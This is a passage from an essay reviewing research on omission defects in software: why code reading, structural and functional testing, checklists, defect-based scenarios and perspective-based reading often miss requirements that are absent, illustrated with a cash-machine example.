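The difference between the two larger PRS inspections comes from the stage, meaning both the material (a design or code) and what the inspectors were looking for in it. It can't come from the definition, because the same team used the same form on the same product. The difference doesn't show how long omissions last.

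Glass put omissions at 30 to 50 per cent of defects, and Duraes and colleagues put them at 64 per cent. Both studied late defects, so timing doesn't explain the difference. Some of it comes from their definitions, since Glass included errors in manuals and comments, while Duraes and colleagues counted only faults in code and classified them down to a single missing clause. The rest may be due to the programs, which had little in common.

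Omissions make up about a third of the defects found in IBM's code inspections and nearly two thirds of those fixed by the open-source patches. Of the comparisons here, this one best supports the view that inspections and tests let omissions through. Part of the rise again comes from definitions, since counting missing "and" clauses as wrong conditions lowers the later figure to about 56 per cent. The remaining gap of more than 20 points could be due to the stage at which the defects were found. It could also be due to differences between the programs, because the missing share varied by even more than that between programs in the study by Duraes and colleagues.

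Whether omissions appear to last longer than other errors depends on what counts as an omission in IBM's sample report. If every missing item counts, the early share is 35 per cent, slightly higher than Glass's late share of 30 per cent, so omissions don't appear to last longer. If only missing logic counts, the early share is 9 per cent (33 of 348 errors), and Glass's late share is about three times as high.

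## Why reading and testing miss what is absent

When researchers gave people programs containing defects the researchers already knew about, people were often only slightly worse at finding omissions than other defects, and in some comparisons they were no worse. This is despite readers and testers both having reasons to do worse on omissions. For tests derived from the code, the reason looks almost conclusive.

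### What the reader has to supply

Most of the questions a reader asks about a specification come from its wording. The word "balance" in the withdrawal specification can lead a careful reader to ask about overdrafts, but nothing in the wording leads them to ask what happens when the dispenser jams. That question has to come from a reference or from memory, perhaps of a cash machine that failed to dispense the reader's money.

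Confirming an omission is also more work than confirming an error in the text. A reader can confirm that "less" should be "greater" by rereading one sentence, but has to search the whole document to be sure that no rule about jams exists. In a long specification, the rule could be in a chapter on hardware that a colleague is reviewing, and the reader may be tempted to assume it's there.

The author's framing narrows the range of omissions a reader thinks of. The five rules all concern whether this customer may have this money, so a reader looking for missing cases will probably think of expired cards, daily limits and stolen PINs. Those may be real omissions, but they all concern the customer rather than the machine, where the jam occurs.

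A more rigid notation can make some omissions visible. If the analyst writes the withdrawal as a table, with a row for each step and columns for success and failure, the row for dispensing has an empty cell under "failure". That cell exists only if the analyst thought to include a column for failure. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues note that people often report finding omissions when they formalise requirements, although there is little quantitative data on the effect.

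### The psychology of absence

Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty, the feature-positive effect, with much simpler material. Animals and people learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence. Pigeons choosing between two displays readily learn to peck the one with an extra dot when it brings food, but they have great trouble when the display without the dot brings food. Consumer researchers call people's insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect", as when a shopper confidently judges a camera from a description that leaves out its battery life.

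An experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 as *Fault Trees* is closer to the reviewer's situation. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "other". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, to which the first group had attributed 39 per cent of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47 per cent to "other", but they attributed only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

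Applying these findings to software review is an inference. Nobody asked the participants to look for missing branches, and a reviewer told to look for omissions may do better. Some of the effect may also come from people spreading their estimates over whatever categories they see. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a specification with five sensible rules feels more complete than it is.

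### A branch that nobody wrote

Testers choose their inputs in two main ways. In functional testing they work from the specification, and in structural testing they work from the source code, trying to execute as much of it as possible. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute, and can be measured in statements or in branches, which are the possible outcomes of each condition.

Here is a small Python function for the withdrawal:

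```python
def withdraw(balance, amount, dispenser):
    if amount > balance:
        return balance, "refused"
    balance = balance - amount
    dispenser.pay(amount)
    return balance, "paid"
```

Suppose that `dispenser.pay` returns `False` if the notes jam. A tester with a working dispenser tries to withdraw 150 from a balance of 100 and gets back 100 and "refused", then withdraws 40 and gets back 60 and "paid". Both tests pass, and together they execute every statement and both outcomes of the only condition, so a coverage tool reports 100 per cent statement and branch coverage. If the notes jammed during the second withdrawal, the function would still return 60 and "paid".

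Now suppose the programmer had thought of jams and replaced the line that calls the dispenser:

```python
    if not dispenser.pay(amount):
        return balance + amount, "failed"
```

The same two tests never execute the second of these lines, so the tool would flag it. The report can therefore reveal a missing test for jams only if the programmer has already written code to handle them. With the same tests, the better program, which handles jams, has lower coverage than the one that omits them.

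*Code Coverage Analysis*, a page by the coverage-tool maker Bullseye, states that "structural testing cannot find errors of omission". *Got You Covered* (2008), a column for testers, similarly says that coverage tools can't detect that a potentially valuable function is missing. It adds that source code doesn't give the whole picture, because most programs interact with other software and hardware. For example, nothing in `withdraw` shows that the dispenser can jam.

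Functional tests are similarly limited by the specification they are based on. A tester working from the five rules would try amounts below, equal to and above the balance, and all of these tests would pass. If the specification had a sixth rule about jams, the tester would jam the dispenser and discover that the programmer had forgotten that rule. Marick therefore has good reason to separate omissions in coding from omissions in requirements. Tests based on the specification can expose omissions in coding, but to find a missing requirement the tester needs knowledge from another source.

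Mutation tools partly get around this by making small changes to a program and checking whether any test then fails. If a tool deleted the call to `dispenser.pay` and both tests still passed, the tester would realise they had never checked whether any notes came out, and thinking about the dispenser might lead to the question about jams. A programmer who had written a coverage tool called GCT reported in a discussion on Cook's website that such tools weren't "wildly successful" at signalling omissions. Although GCT could make more kinds of change, the programmer still concluded that the approach was a dead end.

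### Basili and Selby's experiment

The best-known test of these expectations is Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), the full report behind their 1987 journal article. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals had an average of ten years' experience.

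There were four programs, of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of bibliographic references. They contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and some added for the experiment. Basili and Selby classed 10 as omissions and 24 as commissions. Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program:

- Code readers received the specification and the source code, without comments. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared this with the specification.
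- Functional testers received the specification and a program they could run, but no source code.
- Structural testers received the source code and a description of the input format, and wrote tests to execute every statement. Only then did they see the specification and compare it with the output.

| Technique | Omission faults found | Commission faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 55.8% | 54.3% |
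| Functional testing | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Structural testing | 39.2% | 44.3% |

Structural testers found significantly fewer omissions than the other two groups, as the mechanism predicts. But they also found fewer commission faults, and their detection rates for the two kinds differed by only about 5 points. Code readers did equally well on both, and functional testers did slightly better on omissions. Basili and Selby tested the differences between techniques, not between omissions and commissions. Individual results for omissions also had standard deviations of about 40 points, so the small differences between omissions and commissions within each group may be chance.

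Omissions were 29 per cent of the faults at the start. With these detection percentages, the formula gives their share of the remaining faults as about 31 per cent after structural testing, 29 per cent after code reading and 26 per cent after functional testing. If detection rates in practice were like these, they could explain very little of the difference between IBM's code inspections, where about a third of the defects were omissions, and the open-source patches, where nearly two thirds were.

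Structural testers found some omissions because many omissions affect ordinary inputs. The text formatter lacked the logic to reduce several blanks to one, so anyone who typed two blanks in a row could see the fault in the output, whatever the test was for. An omission in the database program was much harder to find. The program had room for 500 keywords and 1,000 references but never checked whether either limit had been reached. A tester would have to supply more than 500 different keywords, or more than 1,000 references to them, to expose the fault. No statement in the code needs such input to run, and the specification doesn't mention a limit.

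Basili and Selby also recorded which faults were visible in a tester's output but missing from the tester's report. Structural testers found 39 per cent of the omissions and overlooked another 21 per cent in this way, so their tests must have exposed roughly 60 per cent, against roughly 77 per cent for functional tests. Across both techniques, testers overlooked visible omissions about as often as visible commission faults (18.5 per cent and about 20 per cent), so omissions that produced wrong output were no harder to notice than commission faults that did.

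Basili and Selby report that 44 per cent of structural testers found no omissions in the program they tested. None of the programs had more than four omissions, and the list program had only one, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The professionals covered an average of 97 per cent of statements, but the number of faults testers found did not correlate with the coverage they achieved.

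Basili and Selby acknowledge that the classification is also open to argument. When asked to replace a record that doesn't exist, the database program prints an error message and then adds the record anyway. They classed this as a commission fault, but a programmer could repair it by adding an "else" so that the program stores the record only when there is no error. That makes it an omission by the definition used here. Reclassifying even a few faults would noticeably change percentages based on ten faults.

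### Branch testing in eight replications

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment, run eight times with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. It used three C programs, each with seven planted faults, three of them omissions. In equivalence partitioning, a form of functional testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests each group. In branch testing, a form of structural testing, the tests must exercise both outcomes of every condition.

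On average, 79 per cent of students using equivalence partitioning and 78 per cent of those using branch testing produced a test that exposed a given fault. The two techniques were equally effective for every type of fault, including omissions. This contradicts the unqualified claim that structural testing can't find omissions. Structural testing also did better here than in Basili and Selby's study.

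One possible reason is that branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage. If a programmer writes an "if" and forgets the "else", tests can execute every statement without the condition ever being false. Branch testing requires at least one test where it is false, which is when the missing "else" matters. A less encouraging reason is that Juristo and colleagues chose only faults that all three of their techniques could detect. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the omissions that structural testing should be worst at finding, like the database's missing check on its capacity.

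Code readers found only 47 per cent of the faults. The comparison with testers is uneven, because a reader had to report the fault, while a tester only had to write a test that would expose it. Among the readers' results, there was no consistent disadvantage for omissions:

| Type of fault | Easier for code readers | Harder for code readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Missing error message | Misspelt error message |
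| Initialisation | Missing initial value | Wrong initial value |
| Control | Wrong condition | Missing condition |

Only the missing condition fits the expectation that absence is harder to see, and even this tendency varied between replications. Supposedly identical faults also behaved differently in different programs, and Juristo and colleagues concluded that they needed another classification. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), an earlier replication, found that the techniques were consistently much more effective in combination, which makes sense if each misses different faults.

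### When the specification is what has the gap

All of these code readers had a specification to compare with the program, and for most of the omissions it described what was missing. In stepwise reading, they then compare two descriptions and can notice a difference whichever one is missing something. This probably explains why they did so well on omissions. It also means the experiments hardly test the harder case, in which the specification itself lacks a rule.

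In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) planted faults of known types in a requirements document and gave it to nine independent teams. They examined the overall detection rate, which was low, and how difficult each type of fault was to find relative to the others. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* that the document described a railway control system and that a single team of three students found an average of 35.1 per cent of its faults in six hours. That average doesn't separate missing requirements from other faults.

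Kantorowitz and colleagues ran their own experiments on two much shorter documents, for a costume shop and a missile launcher. The faults they planted were missing information, missing functions, and contradictory or ambiguous statements. A single team of final-year students found about 39 per cent of the faults in the first document and 36 per cent in the second, well below the 56 per cent of omissions that Basili and Selby's code readers found. The gap is consistent with readers needing a reference, but the people and the material were different, and the rates again combine omissions with contradictions, which a reader can find from the text alone.

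In one run on the costume shop document, seven teams together missed 3 of the 18 faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues ranked the faults by how many teams found them, not by type, so the ranking doesn't show whether those three were omissions.

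## Checklists and defect-specific scenarios for reading requirements

A reader without a complete reference needs something else to prompt the search for what is missing, and the oldest such aid is a checklist. Fagan thought it was easy to tell people to find errors but "quite another problem" for them to find any, so he wanted inspectors taught or prompted. His sample checklist for design logic has 19 questions under the same three headings as his forms: 14 under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra". The questions under "missing" include "Are all constants defined?" and "Are registers being restored on exits?"

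### What a checklist can expose

Each of the 14 questions starts from something the design probably contains, such as a constant, a keyword, a register or a queue. The reader finds each instance and checks that whatever usually goes with it is there too. This works well for omissions where the reference is a convention, because the list supplies the convention. The question closest to the jammed dispenser is whether an interrupt could occur while the program is changing a queue and, if so, whether a lock protects the queue. The reader can start from the queue even if the design never mentions interrupts.

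Fagan suggested building a checklist by inspecting a representative piece of work, collecting a suitable number of errors, and analysing them by type, origin, cause and the clues that reveal them. The team then writes questions from this analysis and revises them with experience. A checklist built this way therefore covers only omissions that somebody has already found elsewhere. The bank's team would have no question about jams until a machine had jammed, unless it borrowed a list from a team that had already dealt with one. If inspectors regularly overlook some kind of omission, it stays off their list until testers or customers report it.

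A checklist can cover more omissions if its questions are more general. "What happens if the dispenser jams?" is useful for one kind of machine, while "What happens if each device fails?" would also expose a missing rule about the receipt printer. But a general question leaves more work to the reader, and "Is anything missing?" covers every omission without helping the reader find any. Some omissions are also too specific to the problem to be on a list from earlier projects. For example, whether an account with an overdraft may go below zero depends on the bank, and a question general enough to include that rule would probably be something like "Are the rules complete?"

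### How defect-based reading works

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, argue that checklists are unsystematic because the questions are general and come with no concrete strategy for answering them. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested an alternative, now known as defect-based reading, in which each team member looks for different defects by following a procedure called a scenario. The argument for dividing the work is that reviewers who all have the same general task will overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They took the idea of separate responsibilities from David Parnas and David Weiss, who in 1985 proposed design reviews where each reviewer reads for a specific purpose, with a specialised questionnaire. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with professional developers.

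The researchers started from a classification of faults, their word for defects, with four kinds of omission and four of commission. They turned it into a checklist by adding detailed questions from several industrial checklists, then replaced some of those questions with procedures. This produced three scenarios, for inconsistent data types, incorrect functionality, and missing or ambiguous functionality. The last of these has three steps:

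1. For each functional requirement, identify the precision, response time and similar properties it needs, and check that the document gives them.
2. For each requirement, identify all the events that the system monitors. Look for a sequence of events that allows more than one output value, and for a sequence that gives no output value at all.
3. For each mode of the system, identify the monitored events again, and look for a sequence that would allow the system to enter two or more modes.

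The first step, applied to the withdrawal rules, would expose the missing limit on how long the customer waits for the bank. In the second step, the reader would list the events (a card, a PIN, an amount, an answer from the bank) and try sequences of them. In one sequence, the bank never answers after the customer enters the amount, and no rule gives an output for that case.

The jam is harder to find because a reader who lists only the events in the five rules won't list it, and no sequence of those events includes it. If the document had a section on interfaces that mentioned a jam sensor, the reader would add its signal to the list and soon discover that no rule responds to it. The scenario is good for finding missing combinations of things the document mentions somewhere, but it helps much less when the event itself is missing.

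The steps also cover more than one kind of defect. A sequence with two possible outputs is an ambiguity or a contradiction, and a sequence with no output is an omission. In the scenario for data types, the reader also checks for omissions by verifying that the data objects in the overview appear in the interface description.

### The experiment of 1995

The participants were 48 graduate students on a course in formal methods, in two runs of 24. More than half had at least two years of experience in industry. The researchers gave them two 75-minute lectures and a practice inspection of a specification for lifts, and formed 16 teams of three. Each team then inspected two documents:

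- The specification for a water level monitoring system, part of a steam generating plant, had 24 pages and 42 known faults.
- The specification for a car's cruise control had 31 pages and 26 known faults.

Both documents had an overview in ordinary English, but the remaining sections used SCR, a notation that sets out requirements in tables. The researchers listed the faults they found, which were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted the documents to a standard format. These faults are more realistic than deliberately planted ones, but the total leaves out any that the researchers overlooked.

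Ad hoc readers received only the fault classification. Checklist readers also received the checklist, and all three members of a team used the same one. In a scenario team, each member received one of the three scenarios. All readers worked alone for up to two hours, and each team then met for up to two hours to compile a common list.

Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, because the researchers feared that these readers would otherwise carry the procedures over, undetected, into ad hoc or checklist reading. As a result, eight of the students' 11 scenario inspections were in the second round, while 10 of the 13 ad hoc inspections were in the first. Practice could therefore have inflated the scenario results, but detection rates didn't differ significantly between the rounds, so it probably explains little. The researchers couldn't rule out that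 the teams using only scenarios happened to be more capable.

Porter and Votta used the same documents and methods with 18 developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telecommunications equipment. These are the average team detection rates from both experiments:

| Group and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
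| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams found 51 per cent of the faults with scenarios and 35 per cent with the other two methods combined. Professional teams found 38 and 21 per cent respectively. The differences between methods were statistically significant in both groups. However, the professionals' result comes from only 12 inspections. Three teams carried out the four that used scenarios, finding between 27 and 55 per cent of the faults.

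Checklists averaged lower than ad hoc reading in every row of the table, although the difference among students could easily be chance. Porter and Votta found ad hoc reading significantly better than checklists among the professionals, but they conclude only that checklists were "no more effective". The comparison was a little unfair to checklists, because the classification given to the ad hoc readers named four kinds of omission and so served as a short checklist.

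### Did the scenarios expose omissions?

Porter and colleagues found that scenario readers were better than the others at detecting the faults their scenarios targeted, and no worse at detecting the rest. The second result is important because a narrow task could easily have made readers ignore other faults. When the researchers later applied the scenarios themselves, they estimated that the three together addressed only about half of the faults covered by the checklist. The best student team found 31 of the 42 faults (74 per cent) in the water level document. If the scenarios covered about half of those 42 faults, at least ten or so of the 31 were outside all three.

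The experiment doesn't give a separate detection rate for omissions. The researchers recorded which readers were responsible for finding each fault, but one group was responsible for both missing and ambiguous functionality. Other omissions, such as a missing interface, could belong to a different scenario or to none. The better results on targeted faults are encouraging, since one of the three targets consists largely of omissions, but readers may have found many more ambiguities and only a few more missing requirements. The researchers could have settled this by marking each fault as an omission or a commission, which the classification already allowed.

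### What the meetings added

The researchers measured the value of the meetings by comparing each team's final list with what its members had written down beforehand. A meeting gain is a fault that first comes up at the meeting, and a meeting loss is a fault that a member had found but the team didn't report. The three members of one scenario team had found 6, 9 and 18 of the 42 faults in the water level document, and the team reported 23. The team had lost at least one fault that a member had found and gained at least one that no member had found.

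| Average per inspection, as a share of known faults | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Gained at the meeting | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Lost at the meeting | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Net | -3.3% | -1.7% |

Porter and Votta judged that neither net figure differed significantly from zero. They suggest that some reviewers were talked out of faults they had found, and that others forgot theirs or couldn't reconstruct them. The meetings took place a day or two after the reading, but in practice the gap is often one or two weeks, so the losses may well be larger.

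Fagan's teams, by contrast, found most errors at the meeting. His inspectors prepared mainly to understand the material, while these readers were supposed to find faults before they met, so there was less left to discover. The specification writers were also absent, and in a real inspection their answers to questions might have helped the readers find more faults. The experiments show that a meeting adds little after people have searched hard on their own. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, point out that meetings may also be useful for reaching agreement, sharing knowledge and making decisions.

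Omissions may be especially easy to lose. Reviewers were asked to record the page and line of each fault on the report form, and a missing requirement has neither. At the meeting, one member paraphrased the existing requirements in turn while the others raised issues, so a reviewer who had noticed a missing case had to decide which requirement to raise it under. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers reported the losses for all kinds of fault together.

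### The replications

Porter and his colleagues packaged their materials so that others could repeat the experiment, and three groups in Europe did so with the same two specifications. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, report a replication at the University of Bari in 1997. James Miller, Murray Wood and Marc Roper ran another at the University of Strathclyde, and Kristian Sandahl and colleagues ran one at Linköping University, both published in 1998. Regnell and colleagues summarise all of them:

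| Experiment | Participants | Scenarios compared with | Did scenarios do significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | 48 students, US | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Porter and Votta | 18 professionals, US | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Fusaro and colleagues | 30 at a university, Italy | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Miller, Wood and Roper | 50 at a university, Scotland | Checklist | Only on cruise control |
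| Sandahl and colleagues | 24 at a university, Sweden | Checklist | No |

In Bari, scenario readers weren't significantly better even at finding the faults their scenarios targeted, where an advantage should be easiest to see. The negative findings replicated best. Checklists again did no better than ad hoc reading in Bari, and meetings again produced no net gain in Bari or Strathclyde.

Small samples explain the failed replications less well than one might expect. The smallest experiment, at Lucent, found a significant advantage for scenarios, while the largest, at Strathclyde, found one on only one of its two documents. Among the American students, team results typically varied by about 11 percentage points around the average for the method, and scenario teams beat checklist teams by 19 points. By a rough calculation, a difference of that size would reach significance more than four times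 in five with eight inspections per method, which 24 people in teams of three could supply by inspecting both documents. So if scenarios helped as much in Europe as in Maryland, one of the European results could be bad luck, but it would be surprising if all three were.

In 1999, Will Hayes tried to reconcile the five experiments with a meta-analysis, which combines the measured effects of separate studies. According to Regnell and colleagues, he found that the effects varied too much between experiments to be treated as a single effect, and that the two American experiments resembled each other most. His two explanations were that the American participants were more familiar with the notation and that cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones.

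The explanation about cars doesn't fit Strathclyde, where scenarios helped with the cruise control document but not the water level one. If unfamiliarity with cruise control had stopped the scenarios from working, the result should have been the reverse. (One could argue that people who know little about a product benefit more from a procedure, but then the Americans should have benefited less.) The American students gained no more from scenarios on the cruise control document than on the water level one, with a 14-point advantage over ad hoc reading on both.

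Familiarity with the notation is a more convincing explanation, because the scenarios depend on it. A scenario reader has to find every monitored event and every mode in the tables before asking what is missing, and one still learning to read the tables could spend most of the two hours on that. An ad hoc reader can skip a confusing table and look for problems elsewhere. Fusaro and colleagues report difficulty applying the American materials to their own setting, which they attribute to different cultures and skills, and they list hypotheses for their negative result. Regnell and colleagues caution that the existing data can't test Hayes's explanations. An experiment could test the one about notation by training half of its readers thoroughly in the notation and the other half only briefly.

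The materials also differed because Sandahl and colleagues added defects to the list of known ones, which shows that the original list was incomplete. The additions also change what a detection rate measures. If most of them were outside the three scenarios, for example, they would dilute any advantage in detecting targeted faults.

Porter and Votta described their experiments as a test of the concept and didn't give enough detail for others to write new scenarios. They strongly suspected that each organisation would have to develop and customise its own. This caveat makes the European results less damaging to the idea of defect-based reading, but it also makes the idea harder to refute, since anyone can blame a failed replication on scenarios that didn't suit the readers. A team that wants to find missing requirements therefore has to write and try out procedures for its own kind of document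 first, which takes a lot more work than copying a checklist.

Scenario readers had both a procedure to follow and a narrower task than checklist readers, and either difference could explain their higher detection rates. Lanubile's *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* separated the two in an experiment with 43 graduate students in Bari. One group used scenarios and the other used focused checklists. Both techniques were perspective-based, meaning that each reader took the part of one user of the document, but only the scenarios actively guided the reading. Lanubile found no evidence that this guidance affected the number of defects found or the efficiency of finding them, and readers accepted the focused checklists better. If that holds more generally, a team could get much of the benefit of scenarios by giving each reader a short checklist on a different subject,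 with one reader responsible for missing cases.

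## Perspective-based reading of requirements

Perspective-based reading (PBR) divides the work among reviewers by the people who will later use the requirements, while defect-based reading divides it by class of defect. One reviewer reads as the tester, another as the designer and a third as the end user, and each drafts a rough version of what that person would produce from the document. The tester writes test cases, the designer outlines a design, and the user writes part of a manual or a set of use cases (step-by-step accounts of somebody using the system). Researchers at the University of Maryland developed the technique with NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. Basili and colleagues assumed that three narrow readings would together cover more of a document than three general ones.

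### The procedure

Each reviewer follows a scenario of a few pages. *Application of the perspective-based reading technique in the nuclear I&C context* (Lahtinen, 2012), which adapts PBR for control systems in nuclear power plants, describes the usual structure. An introduction explains what the user whose perspective the reviewer takes needs from the document, instructions explain what to build, and questions direct the reviewer to possible defects while building it.

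In the original tester's scenario, the reader makes up a test or set of tests for each requirement, using his or her standard approach to testing. The reader also answers five questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Do you have all the information you need to identify what you are testing and to make up reasonable test cases?
2. Would a similar test for another requirement give a contradictory result?
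3. Can you be sure the test will yield the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could the implementer interpret the requirement in another way, and would that affect the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what you know about the application?

The first question is the most useful for omissions. A test case consists of an input and an expected result, and a tester who can't find the result in the document has to leave a blank. Someone who only reads the requirement can easily miss the same gap, because the sentence is grammatical and sounds complete.

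One requirement from the cash machine document in the NASA experiment shows how this works. The bank's computer receives a card's serial number and password, checks whether the bank issued the card, and returns "valid" or "invalid" for the bank code. A tester would naturally try a genuine card with a wrong password. This requirement does nothing with the password, so the tester has to find another requirement that checks the password or report that one is missing.

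### Reading the withdrawal rules three ways

A tester who works through the five withdrawal rules quickly finds several omissions. Under rule 1 the machine checks the PIN with the bank, but a test with a wrong PIN has no expected result. A request for 35 also has no expected result if the machine holds only tens and twenties. After a refusal under rule 3, the tester can't tell whether rule 5 still applies, and therefore whether the customer gets the card back.

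The tester has less trouble with Rule 4. With a balance of 100 and a request for 40, the expected result is 40 in notes and a balance of 60, so the tester can fill in every value. The tester gets stuck only if their standard approach includes a test in which each device fails. The scenario doesn't require such a test, but a tester who writes one will see at once that the rules don't specify the resulting balance.

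The designer draws the machine, the bank and the messages between them, which exposes the missing message formats and the missing time limit on the bank's answer. The designer also has to define the operation that pays out the notes, including what it returns. In a careless sketch it returns nothing, and the design looks finished. If it returns success or failure, the designer has to decide what happens after a failure. That step would probably involve a message asking the bank to restore the money, which the rules don't include.

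A reader in the user's role could write a use case that just repeats the five rules in the customer's words, and would then miss the jam. But many use case templates have a section for exceptions, and a reader who fills it in for the step "the customer takes the notes" will probably think of notes that don't come out. Writing a manual would help too, since customers will want to know what to do when that happens.

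All three readers could therefore find the missing rule, but none is certain to. Building an artifact exposes an omission when the artifact has a place for the missing information. Whether it has a place for failures depends on the reader's habits or template.

The choice of perspectives matters for the same reason. Lahtinen asked who would use the requirements during the life of a nuclear plant, which can be about 60 years, and added a maintainer to the usual three perspectives. A cash machine also needs maintenance, and someone who drafted its servicing instructions would have to list the ways the dispenser fails, including jamming.

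### The experiment at NASA

Basili and colleagues ran their experiment twice with volunteer NASA developers, 12 in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 in June 1995. Each reader spent a Monday reviewing two documents with the usual NASA technique, which relied on recognising types of concern the laboratory had accumulated over time. On Wednesday each reader learned one perspective and used it on two other documents. Half the documents were "generic": the cash machine document and a similar one for a parking garage, which had 27 planted defects. The others came from NASA's own field, flight dynamics, and had 15 planted defects each.

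The readers worked alone, partly because there were too few of them to form enough real teams. To estimate what teams would have found, the researchers combined the findings of three readers, one from each perspective, and averaged over every possible team. For the usual technique, they combined any three readers.

| Run and documents | Readers | Individuals, usual | Individuals, PBR | Simulated teams, usual | Simulated teams, PBR |
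|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 12 | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| Pilot, NASA | 12 | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, generic | 14 | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 13 | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

For individuals, only the difference on the generic documents in 1995 was statistically significant. Teams needed a different test, because each reader belongs to many simulated teams and their scores aren't independent. Half the readers had used PBR on one document and half on the other. The researchers swapped readers between these two groups in every possible way and recalculated the advantage of PBR each time. If the technique made no difference, the advantage in the real grouping would be unlikely to rank near the top. In 1995 it ranked second out of 3,003 on the generic documents and 67th out of 1,716 on the NASA documents. Both results are significant at the 5 per cent level,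 but neither pilot result is.

Much of the teams' advantage may come from each member finding more defects, rather than from different perspectives finding different defects. If three readers found defects independently, and all defects were equally easy to find, the individual rates for generic documents in 1995 would produce team rates of 57 per cent with the usual technique and 69 per cent with PBR. That is a difference of nearly 12 points, compared with the 14 that the researchers observed. On the NASA documents, the same calculation accounts for about 3 of the 6 points.

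### Familiar and unfamiliar documents

PBR helped less with the documents that the NASA developers knew best. Several readers admitted being tempted to fall back on their usual technique, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." The perspectives also overlapped more on these documents. In 1995, readers from all three perspectives found 8 of the 15 defects in one flight dynamics document, but only 5 of the 23 that anyone found in the cash machine document. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a typical reader found about half the defects in a NASA document and under a third of those in a generic one.

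The timetable may also have contributed. The readers reviewed the generic documents second on the Monday, when they may have been tired, and first on the Wednesday. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that this order favoured PBR on the generic documents and worked against it on the others.

Changes to the experiment affected detection rates much more than the reading technique did. Between the two runs, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, added training on that kind of document and moved the readers from their own desks to a classroom. Detection rates on the NASA documents rose from about 14 to about 49 per cent. Organisations that want reviewers to find more defects might do well to start with shorter documents and fewer interruptions.

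Basili and colleagues don't report how many omissions the readers found. They suggest that if the user's perspective turned out to be the best at exposing omissions, a team expecting many of them could include extra readers who take that perspective, but the experiment didn't test whether it is the best.

### Replications, and what they found about omissions

Ciolkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison in Kaiserslautern in 1997, with groups of 25 and 26 participants at a university and the same two generic documents. According to Regnell and colleagues, both individuals and simulated teams found significantly more defects with PBR than with ad hoc reading. Forrest Shull, one of the original researchers, found the same for individuals in a study of 66 participants at Maryland in 1998. Ciolkowski and colleagues also compared the three perspectives on five classes of defect and found no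 significant differences, but that comparison doesn't show whether PBR readers found more omissions than ad hoc readers.

The Brazilian replications do give separate figures for omissions. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, compared PBR with a checklist among 18 undergraduates at each of two universities. The replications used the same generic documents but with longer lists of known defects, 37 for the cash machine and 32 for the garage. Every student read one document with the checklist and later the other with PBR, for up to 105 minutes each.

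Students found few defects with either technique, an average of 11.7 per cent with the checklist and 13.8 per cent with PBR. The difference wasn't significant, and neither were the differences between simulated teams. Separating the omissions from the other defects gives a more interesting result:

| Document | Defects | Average reader with checklist | Average reader with PBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 14 omissions | 4.4% | 6.7% |
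| Cash machine | 23 others | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Parking garage | 12 omissions | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| Parking garage | 20 others | 17.2% | 13.9% |

Students using the checklist were much worse at finding omissions than other defects. The experiments on code, where readers had a specification to compare with the program, did not consistently show this gap. The Brazilian figures therefore support the view that omissions are hardest to find when information is missing from the requirements themselves, although the evidence comes from only 26 omissions in two documents.

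PBR readers found more omissions than checklist readers in both documents and at both universities. In total, students found an omission 57 times with PBR and 34 times with the checklist. They found other defects 113 times with PBR and 109 times with the checklist, but the results differed by document. PBR readers found 16 more of these defects in the cash machine document and 12 fewer in the garage document.

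However, PBR didn't increase the number of different omissions that the students found. On each document, 18 students used the checklist and 18 used PBR. Together, the checklist readers found 15 of the 26 omissions, and the PBR readers also found 15. The omissions that were found tended to be noticed by more PBR readers than checklist readers, but no PBR reader found the other 11. Some of those may resemble the jam, in that nothing the readers built had a place for the missing rule.

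Designers found omissions 20 times, testers 19 and users 18, so these results give no reason to add readers from the user's perspective. Fabbri and colleagues didn't test the omission figures for significance, and since every student used PBR second, practice could explain part of the gain. But practice should also have helped students find other defects, and they found fewer of those with PBR on the garage document.

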